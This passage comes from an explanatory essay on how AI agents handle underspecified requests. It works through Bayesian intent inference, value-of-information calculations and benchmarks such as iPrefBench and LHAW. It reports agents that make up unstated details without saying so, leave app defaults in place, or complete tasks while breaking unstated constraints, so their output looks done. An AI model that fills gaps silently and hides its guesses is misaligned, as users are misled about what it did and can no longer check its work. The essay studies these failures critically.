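| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents aren't to blame for the whole drop in scores. One question was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. The stripped version had only "a fungus", and no agent could have guessed which one. DR Tulu wrote about other worm-trapping fungi and the structure of mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The columns on the right are better evidence for premise 4, since an agent can notice that "a fungus" is unspecific even if it can't work out which fungus is meant. However, DR Tulu's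 public version doesn't support follow-up messages, so its designers may never have expected it to ask for clarification.

Citations were about as accurate for stripped questions as for full ones. On the two tests that allowed the comparison, the share of DR Tulu's cited documents that supported its claims was 50.5% with full questions and 50.9% with stripped ones. For GPT-5.4, the share went from 70.9% to 68.8%, a change that was not statistically significant. An agent can find real sources even when it answers a different question from the one the person meant. When Wen and colleagues removed "post-tonsillectomy" from a question about using the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. A citation check compares a claim with its source, so, like a validation rule, it doesn't show whether the result is what the person wanted.

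The agents' searches help explain how they went wrong. When given less information, they used fewer words from the user's question and more words that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had read, which suggests they were relying on what they had learned in training. They also found more new documents but did not use them more when choosing later searches.

When the agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more of their score than reports by agents that showed no sign of noticing. These larger losses may reflect harder questions rather than any harm from stating assumptions. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook a gap when the meaning is easy to guess, and notice it when the question is badly unclear. Separating the two explanations would require giving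 agents the same questions with and without an instruction to state their assumptions.

Stating an assumption also adds no information about what the user wants, so there is little reason to expect it to improve the first report. It helps mainly afterwards, by letting the user correct a wrong guess. The scores covered only the report, so they did not reflect the value of a note that would have let a biologist see at once that the agent had the wrong fungus.

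## Inferring what the person meant

An agent that notices an unclear request doesn't always have to ask about it. An assistant who has booked a customer's dinners for ten years would probably know what she means by "a table for seven", and would annoy her if he kept checking. A serious objection to rebuilding a form's checks is therefore that a capable agent can work out the intent, so it needs neither the form nor a replacement. Whether the objection holds depends on what inferring intent requires and how well agents do it.

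### What listeners assume about speakers

People leave much of what they mean unsaid. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, one person says she is low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The second person doesn't say whether the station is open, but the reply would be useless if they thought it was closed, so she can assume it is open.

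Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained such inferences with a cooperative principle, under which people say what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. He divided it into maxims of quantity (say enough, but not too much), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, including by avoiding ambiguity). He thought people expect the same of any joint work. If you need four screws while mending a car, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six.

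An agent can use these expectations to interpret what a person leaves out. If a customer asks for "a table for two at seven on Friday" and doesn't mention where she wants to sit, she probably doesn't mind much, or she would have said so. But if she asks for "a table for four on Friday", the same reasoning suggests that she doesn't mind what time she eats, which is rarely true. More likely she forgot the time, or assumed the agent would ask. An omission is good evidence that the speaker doesn't mind only when she knows what the listener needs. People often don't know this, which is why a form's required fields are useful. Grice warned that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim may mislead the listener.

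### Weighing the two readings of "for seven"

Bayes' rule turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation:

P(intent | words) ∝ P(words | intent) × P(intent)

P(intent), the prior, is how likely each intention was before the person wrote anything. P(words | intent), the likelihood, is how likely someone with that intention would be to choose those words. Multiplying the two for each intention, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is how likely each intention is after reading the words.

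Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, used this rule to predict how people interpret a single word. Their model was an early version of the rational speech act model, in which the listener assumes that the speaker picks informative words. The chance that the speaker picks a word that fits her object is proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects the word fits. Suppose there are three shapes: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. "Blue" fits two of them and "circle" fits one, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. "Blue" and "square" each fit two shapes, so a speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time. If a listener with no initial preference among the shapes hears "blue", she should therefore favour the blue square over the blue circle by 1/2 to 1/3, or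 60% to 40%.

Frank and Goodman had people bet on which object a speaker meant, and the model's predictions correlated with their bets at 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 without the easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100. They had no formula for the prior, so they measured it by asking another group to bet on the same objects after hearing a word they didn't know. An agent also needs a prior, but it can't run a survey for every request.

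Here is the calculation for "Book a table for seven on Friday", with invented numbers. Before the customer writes, there is a 0.05 chance that she wants a table for seven people and a 0.40 chance that she wants one at seven o'clock. For simplicity, this ignores the possibility that she wants both. The remaining 0.55 covers bookings that nobody would describe as "for seven". Someone with a party of seven uses those words with probability 0.6, and someone who wants seven o'clock uses them with probability 0.3, since "at seven" is more usual.

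- Party of seven: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03
- Seven o'clock: 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12

The total is 0.15, so the posteriors are 0.03 / 0.15 = 20% for the party and 0.12 / 0.15 = 80% for the hour. The words are twice as likely if the person meant the party, but parties of seven are so rare that the hour is still more probable.

Knowing something about the customer changes the priors, and can reverse the answer.

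| What the agent knows | Prior, party of seven | Prior, seven o'clock | Posterior, party of seven | Posterior, seven o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 0.05 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% |
| She often eats with six friends on Fridays | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| Her calendar for Friday has "Dinner with Ana, 7 pm" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2% | 98% |

The habit reverses the result, but there is still a one-in-five chance of a mistake, since she may not be seeing her friends this Friday. The calendar entry is about this particular dinner, so it leaves little doubt.

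Even then, the calculation has resolved only the ambiguity. If "seven" is the hour, the party size is still missing. Her words are about equally likely whether she is bringing one guest or three, so the likelihoods cancel out and the posterior for party size is just the prior. An agent that fills in 2 is relying almost entirely on that prior. (Her silence may count slightly against an unusual number, which she would have been more likely to mention.) *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) similarly contrasts ambiguity, which tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are in the request, with missing information, which leaves no trace. The calendar entry helps here too, since dinner with Ana is probably for two.

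### Inferring a goal from what someone does

Actions can also supply evidence that the words lack. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied the same rule to behaviour:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The likelihood comes from assuming that people take fairly efficient routes to their goals. Inverse planning infers a goal from actions, reversing ordinary planning, which chooses actions to suit a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people watched an animation of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked places. Whenever the animation paused, they judged where the dot was heading. When the path so far was the shortest route to two of the places, people rated them about equally likely. Once the dot had passed an obstacle and turned towards one of them, most of the uncertainty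 disappeared. The model that best predicted these judgments allowed the dot to change its goal on the way.

If the customer had just compared private dining rooms, an agent could reasonably lean towards a party of seven. If she had only opened the restaurant's home page, the evidence would fit both goals, as the dot's path did before the obstacle, and a more intelligent agent would do no better. Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and argue that solving it takes strong prior knowledge.

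An agent also has to avoid learning from its own guesses. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), which combines instructions and actions in one model, warns against treating the assistant's actions as evidence of the person's goal. If an agent fills in 2 whenever the party size is missing, its records will soon make it look as if the customer always asks for a table for two.

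### When the person helps the agent understand

The customer could also make herself easier to interpret. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which the human does this. She knows her goal, while the robot knows only how likely each possible goal is. Both get the same payoff, which depends on how well the outcome serves her goal, so she has a reason to teach the robot what it is and the robot has a reason to learn.

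In one of their examples, the goal is some mix of paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose, with invented values, that a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49, and that the robot knows the two values add up to 1 but starts out thinking every split is equally likely. If she were working alone, her best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this as her best effort learns only that she prefers paperclips, not by how much. Its best guess is that a paperclip is worth 0.75, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

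Writing "seven people" instead of "seven" is a similar trade-off, since one extra word could save the evening. But the game assumes that both players know the same prior. A real customer seldom knows what the agent considers likely, so she usually can't tell which word to add. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that, in the best pairs of strategies, the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them as chosen for that purpose. An agent would be mistaken to interpret a hurriedly typed message that way.

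The game also assumes that the human knows her goal, which isn't true of someone who hasn't yet thought about the time. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work covered only very small problems, with around ten or fewer possible goal parameters. The theory is therefore a better guide to what inference requires than to how today's agents behave.

### Which unstated requirements models meet

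Language models don't need an explicit table of priors, because training gives them expectations about what people usually want. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested how well these expectations make up for requirements that a prompt leaves out. They studied the standing instructions that developers write for an application, which have to work for many users. They collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. At least one of three human annotators had judged each requirement important. Each prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, so the researchers could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't.

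The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, dated from August 2024 to January 2025. In 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but this varied widely with the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models almost always met it unstated |
|---|---|
| Concerns the format | 70.7% |
| Came from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
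| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |

Models usually put a summary at the top without being told to, because most readers like one. They were much worse at meeting unstated conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about weather that could disrupt her plans. Developers seem to overlook conditional requirements too, since these made up only 14.3% of the requirements in their existing prompts. Developers often specified what the models would have done anyway.

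Model updates also affected unstated requirements more than stated ones. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 70B. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A developer who had relied on the model to do this without being asked would have gotten fewer such descriptions from the same prompt.

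Stating every requirement also failed. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, the rate dropped to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted. Asking for a description of the code's error handling, for example, made it harder to keep the explanation simple enough for beginners. In other cases, the models neglected some requirements without any obvious conflict. A program that chose which requirements to state raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and cut the prompt's length by more than 40%. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found another reason to leave things out: some constraints in programming tasks led models to a memorized but wrong solution, and removing them improved the code.

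These models are now old, and later tests suggest that only part of the problem has gone away. Yang and colleagues added two tasks, health advice and lesson planning, in which models reliably guessed 25.1% of unstated requirements. They found the same overall pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven newer models as shopping agents. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the constraints visible in the request, but only 69.8% of those it had to take from a description of the shopper. The models' average accuracy was 51.8% when a request implied at most one requirement without stating it, and 27.2% when it implied three or more. Adding explicitly stated requirements had no such effect. Although the studies used different tasks, this is some evidence that newer models can handle a longer list of stated requirements but still have difficulty inferring unstated ones.

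A better prompt can't recover information that exists only in the user's head. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that the harm from underspecified prompts can hardly be reduced without information from the user. Its method produces guidelines for what a prompt for each kind of task should include, much like a form's list of required fields. When models used these guidelines to seek missing information from the user, their solve rate on a set of incompletely specified programming tasks was 33 percentage points higher.

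### Agents that know the customer's habits

A fair test of the objection should give the agent a record of the person's habits and a way to ask the person questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did both. It gave seven agents 130 incomplete phone tasks for an invented user, with a log of 3,051 things she had done across 26 apps. One task was "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log showed which restaurant she meant, but only she knew the time and the number of people. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

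Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but fully succeeded in only 47.7% of the tasks. It got 76.3% of the details right when the log contained the answer, and 51.3% when only the user had it. The other agents got 62.1% to 74.2% of the first kind right and 21.1% to 41.5% of the second. The agents' instructions were to use what they knew about the user first, and to ask when a detail mattered and they couldn't settle it confidently. Even so, Opus 5 asked for only about 44% of the details it couldn't infer, and the others asked for far fewer.

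With no log of the user's history, Qwen3.8-27B got about 35% of the inferable details right, and the 50 most relevant events raised this to 63%. But with more history, it asked for fewer of the details that only the user could supply, down from 33.6% with no log to 21.2% with the full one. This is a problem for the objection, which assumes that an agent with more information about its user will also be able to tell when that information is insufficient.

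Ning and colleagues labelled the mistakes in the failed runs of two agents. In a "silent guess", the agent noticed that a detail was unspecified and made something up. In its reasoning, Qwen often considered asking the user but decided against it. In a "silent default", the agent never treated the detail as a choice. For example, when one agent was asked to book a round trip but given no dates, it left the app's pre-filled dates in place.

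Guesses probably fail more often in this test than in ordinary life, because the researchers chose answers that differed from the app's defaults where possible, whereas designers usually pick defaults that suit most people. But inferring the user's habits was easier than it would be with real people, who are less consistent, because the researchers edited her log wherever the evidence for a habit was weak or mixed. Agents did worse when her latest instruction went against an old habit, or when her habits had recently changed, as when she switched from window seats to aisle seats.

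Adding a separate step before acting, in which the agent compared the task with the log and asked about whatever remained open, raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on details that only the user knew from 41.5% to 82.0%. Its full successes rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, though more of its questions were unnecessary. This supports premise 4. The model could find most of the gaps, but it did so reliably only when its instructions included this step.

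### Visible and hidden defaults

A form's default values are also guesses about what the person wants. The restaurant's page might start with the party size set to 2, which an agent would probably assume as well. But the customer sees the 2 before she submits the form and can change it. The default also stays the same until someone at the restaurant edits the page, while an agent's assumption may vary with the wording of its instructions or the version of the model. People don't always correct the defaults they see, though. Some doctors accepted a prescription form's default values, which they could have changed, and typed the real dose in the notes.

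When an agent fills in a form for someone, that person may never see the defaults. The pre-filled travel dates were on the screen, but only the agent saw them. A design that relies on a person noticing a wrong date stops working when no person is looking.

Sometimes people can tell from the result that an agent guessed wrong. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real conversations in which people asked ChatGPT for code without naming a programming language. ChatGPT mostly wrote Python, and some users then asked for C++, C or Java instead. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) argues that such a default isn't a bug, because the model has to pick something, but that users should be able to change it. Users can easily do that here because anyone who needs C++ will notice that the code is in Python. But unless the agent mentions the number, someone who needs a table for five won't notice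 that it booked for two until they get to the restaurant.

Finished work can also hide the fact that the agent guessed. Huang and colleagues' agents finished about as many tasks when the constraints were left unstated as when they were stated, but they broke the unstated rules. A person who checked only whether the job was done would have missed this. Research agents that fill gaps from their training, as Wen and colleagues found, can produce a well-cited report on the wrong question.

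Asking the agent several times may not reveal the problem either. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. It consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Across three models and three standard sets of programming problems, such consistent mistakes affected about 3% to 32% of tasks, depending on the set. In one set, deliberately making the descriptions unclear raised the rate from about 10% to over 50%.

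Their statistical test shows why repetition can't settle the matter. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of further attempts would behave differently, one needs k matching programs in a row, where:

k = ⌈log 0.05 / log 0.95⌉ = 59

Fifty-nine identical answers would show that the model has a firm default, but not whether that default is right.

The agent can write down its assumptions. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) has a model list its inferred constraints and design decisions alongside the code, so the user can check them without answering questions first. This suits silent guesses best, since the model has already identified a choice. It may help less with silent defaults, because a model that didn't treat the dates as a choice may not list them.

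### When inference is enough

An agent can safely fill a gap when it has evidence that would probably have been different if the answer were different. If six more people were coming on Friday, the customer's calendar probably wouldn't have "Dinner with Ana, 7 pm". If she had changed her favourite restaurant, her recent bookings would show it. In cases like these the objection is right, and asking her to fill in a box would waste her time. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

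The fact that most dinners are for two fails this test, because it is true however many people are coming on Friday. An agent that assumes two for this reason may well be right, but it is using a default, and the customer should be able to see that default. A habit should also be treated as a default when the request suggests that this occasion is different, for example by mentioning "we're celebrating".

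The agent also can't infer missing values until it knows which values it needs. A form listed these as required fields, and without a replacement for that list, the agent can fall back on silent defaults. A well-informed agent can often infer a value instead of asking for it, but it still has to check which values are missing.

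## When a clarifying question is worth asking

Once an agent knows that a value is missing or uncertain, it can ask the customer or go ahead with its best guess. To choose well, it has to weigh the benefit of asking against the trouble.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of asking a clarifying question the value of information. It is the expected loss that the answer would avoid. The expected loss of an action is the harm a mistake would do multiplied by the chance of making it.

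value of information = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss of the best action after the answer

The agent can't know the answer in advance, so the last term is an average over the answers the person might give. The agent should ask if the value of information outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the agent takes "seven" in "Book a table for seven on Friday" to be the hour, with the 20% chance of error calculated earlier. It already knows everything else it needs. The customer loses 20 points if the booking is wrong and 1 point if she has to answer a question (both figures are invented). If the agent guesses, her expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. A clear answer would reduce that to zero, and this saving of 4 points is more than the 1 point she loses by answering, so the agent should ask.

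Now suppose the restaurant allows free cancellation. The agent can book for seven o'clock and tell the customer that it took "seven" to mean the time. If that was wrong, she only has to write back, which is a loss of 3. The expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, less than the loss from asking a question, so the agent should book and state its assumption.

| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Value of asking | What the agent should do |
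|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free cancellation | 20% | 20 | 4 | Ask |
| Free cancellation | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | Book and state the assumption |
| No free cancellation, but her calendar has "Dinner with Ana, 7 pm" | 2% | 20 | 0.4 | Book and state the assumption |

If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. That threshold is 1/20 without free cancellation and 1/3 with it.

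The second row is correct only if the customer reads the agent's note in time. If she misses it and finds out on Friday, the loss is 20 again. Let r be the chance that she reads it in time. The expected loss is 0.2 × (3r + 20(1 − r)), which is below 1 only if r is above 15/17, or about 88%. The chance might be lower than that if the note is at the bottom of a long message.

A customer in a hurry might also pick the wrong option one time in ten, which would leave an expected loss of 2 even after the agent asks. The question is then worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is still enough to justify asking. But a question is worth nothing if no answer would change the booking, however much the agent would learn from it, as with the Italian place by the river.

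### Older work on when and what to ask

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this reasoning to everyday software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, where "mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. His program LookOut read an email and estimated the probability that its recipient wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, offered to help or went ahead with the scheduling. Horvitz's principles included weighing benefits and downsides under uncertainty, using dialogue to resolve the most important uncertainties, and considering what the person is focused on before interrupting.

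His approach gives two thresholds. Suppose that an unwanted appointment counts as a loss of 20, a missed one as a loss of 5 and a question as a loss of 1 (again invented), and let p be the chance that the person wants the appointment. The expected loss is 5p for doing nothing and 20(1 − p) for going ahead. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 95%, and go ahead when it is above 95%. An agent told to book a table can't reasonably do nothing, so only the upper threshold applies.

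In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé used the value of information to choose between questions, in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. They worked with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of help sites where readers often ask for a missing detail before they answer. Someone who can't install a program on Ubuntu, an operating system, might get the question "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" A question about their wifi card would be easy to answer but wouldn't help. Asking whether they have one exact version would help if the answer were yes, but it is probably no. Rao and Daumé scored each question by how useful the post would be with each possible answer added, weighted by how likely that answer was:

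score(question) = Σ P(answer | post, question) × usefulness(post + answer)

This ranks the questions but doesn't settle whether to ask any of them. Li et al.'s paper on the CIGAsk training method points out that earlier work on generating questions concentrated on how to ask and left the decision of when to ask to something else. An agent in the middle of a task has to decide both.

### How much agents gain by asking

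*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much answers to clarifying questions help agents on long tasks. It removed information in a controlled way from tasks in three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, which covers a wide range of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs.

1. A language model picked out the removable details in each set of instructions. It sorted them into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context.
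2. It scored each detail from 0 to 1 for how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one.
3. It gave priority to details with a high value of damage × (1 − guessability), and deleted one or two from each task.
4. Agents attempted the altered tasks, and the researchers sorted the tasks by what happened.

The priority score roughly measures the value of information, since it is highest for details that matter and that an agent can't guess. In one payroll task, the original instructions were to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still named the files but left out the calculation.

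The final set has 285 altered tasks in three classes.

- Outcome-critical (121 tasks): every attempt failed.
- Divergent (94 tasks): the attempts ended in different ways, and at least one succeeded.
- Benign (70 tasks): the agents reliably filled the gap and succeeded.

Pu and colleagues discarded tasks that had turned into different but complete ones. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, it becomes a clear request for all users. No agent could tell that anything was missing, and a form with an optional age field wouldn't catch the omission either.

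Next, they gave the agents a tool for asking questions and told them that critical information might be missing. Another model, GPT-4.1, played the user and had the original instructions. The table shows results for the 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instructions | Details removed, no questions | Details removed, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
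|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered more than half of what Opus 4.5 had lost. The gain came mostly from the outcome-critical tasks, where its success rate rose from 14% to 70%. The rate rose only from 73% to 77% on the divergent tasks and from 90% to 100% on the benign ones. The formula predicts this, because an answer is worth little if the agent would probably have guessed right.

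The gap between 78% and 100% is harder to interpret. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once with full instructions, so those three were bound to score 100%. The models would probably have failed a few of these tasks if they had repeated them with full instructions. Asking questions helped much less on TheAgentCompany, where Opus 4.5 rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. Many of those tasks are hard even with full instructions.

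These models are about a year old, but the newer Opus 5 has the same problem. In the phone tasks described earlier, it asked for fewer than half of the details it couldn't infer.

### Too many questions and too few

GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every MCP-Atlas run, and averaged 1.73 questions when it did, compared with 1.10 for Opus 4.5. It gained 32 percentage points to Opus's 31, so most of the extra questions seem not to have helped. Asking often did help on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, even though it had been told that details might be missing.

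An agent can also ask too much and too little in the same conversation if it asks about unimportant details and misses the important one. Pu and colleagues used a model to review the runs that included questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38% of these runs and too few about the missing information in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%.

The most common fault was the compound question, which combines several questions in one. It is the main reason the judge found fault with the quality of GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of those runs. But compound questions are sometimes fine. "How many people, and what time?" interrupts the customer once instead of twice, and she can answer it in four words. Compound questions do more harm when each part needs some thought, because people tend to answer one part and forget the rest. The simulated user on MCP-Atlas was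 told to answer every part it could, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real person would leave something out.

Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user to see whether agents consider how disruptive a question would be. One described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Another described someone sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Progress in the table is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent completed.

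| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Progress gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked the most questions on outcome-critical tasks when the user was waiting (0.99 per run) and the fewest on benign tasks when the user was a busy executive (0.22). It therefore responded to both the value of an answer and the burden of asking for it. However, the description of the executive included a rule for when to interrupt and an instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so the agent may have followed these without weighing value against burden.

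Returns also diminish quickly as the agent asks more questions. With the busy executive, 124 questions gained 16.7 points over 300 runs, equal to about 50 complete tasks, or one for every 2.5 questions. The next 62 questions, with no description of the user, added the equivalent of 20 tasks, or one for every three questions. The last 80, with the user waiting, added only about seven, or one for every 12. These are rough figures from one model, but they suggest that the average gain per question overstates the value of the last few questions.

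### Why vague wording can do more harm than a gap

Pu and colleagues also made instructions unclear by replacing details with vague or generic phrases instead of deleting them. They tried this in a separate comparison on 233 candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany. One task was to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code, and to centre the values horizontally.

| Change | What the agent read about the colour | Tasks Gemini 3 Flash solved |
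|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Change the background colour | 29.6% |
| Made generic | Change it to "an appropriate color" | 27.5% |
| Made vague | Change it to "a specific shade of blue" | 19.2% |

The vague version contains more information than the other two, since it mentions blue, yet vague versions were the hardest overall. Pu and colleagues explain that phrases like "the file" often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deletion may help them notice that something is missing. In the spreadsheet task, the deletion left the instruction to make sure "all cell values are in their cells", which is strange enough that a careful reader would question it.

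The comparison counted solved tasks rather than questions, so it doesn't confirm the explanation. But Huang and colleagues' results on computer tasks fit the explanation, since their agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. A form has much the same weakness, since a free-text box would accept an ambiguous answer like "the usual time".

### Questions people can answer

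A question about an important detail is still useless if the person doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied this using 500 software bug reports with some of the details hidden. GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5 nano, wrote questions about them, and a question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

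Answerable questions tended to have four features.

| Feature | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the person has | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | The order in which hidden parts of the program run |
| Asks for a specific value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Has a small scope | A ten-line script that shows the bug | A description of the entire system |
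| Asks for something the person can do | Run a test and share the output | Predict what would happen after a rewrite |

Each feature made only a modest difference, and the full report doesn't reliably show what its author knew. Someone who left out her Python version, for example, could probably look it up. But the list is sensible, and it applies equally well to dinner reservations. The customer knows how many people are coming but not whether the kitchen could handle a party of seven at eight, so the agent should ask the restaurant about that.

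A clarifying question is worth asking when the missing detail matters and the user can supply it, and one doesn't guarantee the other. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a coding agent on 700 shortened reports and measured which kinds of detail best predicted success. A description of the error was the best predictor. Software versions were missing from only 3% of the badly underspecified reports they had examined earlier, but their absence seemed to matter a good deal. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this ranking is only a tentative guide to what an agent should ask first.

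### Training models to ask

Recent methods train models to ask clarifying questions through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. What the model learns depends on which responses earn a high reward.

CLARITI, a method by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, rewards a set of questions as a whole, in four stages. The stages check, in order, that the questions ask for something the report doesn't already contain, avoid generic or repeated wording, can be answered, and concern important details. A set that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones, so the model can't earn those rewards by asking for information the report already gives. For example, if a report says that a program stopped with exit code 1, a question asking for the exit code would be easy to answer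 and about the error, but the first stage would reject it.

In a test, CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, sent questions to a simulated user before a separate agent began the repair.

| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

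CLARITI repaired only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so GPT-5 got more answers in total without repairing more bugs. CLARITI seems to have asked about more useful things. For a bug that put stray spaces in a PDF, it requested screenshots, an example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked the reporter to work out whether the spaces were in the intermediate file or came from the typesetting program, which few people could do. In another case, CLARITI asked no questions and all of GPT-5's were unanswerable.

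The second method, from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewards a question by how much the exchange helps a model predict what the user wants. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, so they can calculate:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Dividing by L stops long goals from earning larger rewards. Before this division, an answer that raises the probability of the right reading from 20% to 100% gains log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, while one that raises it from 80% to 100% gains only 0.3. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is zero. The simulated user in training reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise "Can you tell me more?" would earn as much as a good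 question.

A small model was trained this way to ask questions on behalf of an agent doing simulated retail and airline tasks. The agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with no questions, 14.9% with the untrained model, which asked 4.2 questions per task, and 17.8% with the trained model, which asked 1.3. When the model was instead rewarded for questions that another model rated highly, the agent succeeded in only 13.2% of tasks, so a question can look good without being useful. These differences are small, and there were only 50 airline tasks, but the average gain across five agents was similar, at 3.7 percentage points.

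The researchers also varied the maximum number of questions. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased. They think irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent. Too many questions can therefore do harm even when the user is a program that can't become impatient.

CIGAsk, the third method, separates how to ask from when to ask. To teach the model how to ask, Li and colleagues use a reward similar to the last one, comparing the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. One test question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, from a table that covers two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", got back a rewording of its own question, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the right figure.

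A separate model that never changes calculates these probabilities. When the model in training scored its own questions instead, the scores shifted as it learned. It ended up asking for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when the separate model did the scoring.

The reward for "when" depends on whether human labellers had marked the question as ambiguous.

| | The model asks | The model answers directly |
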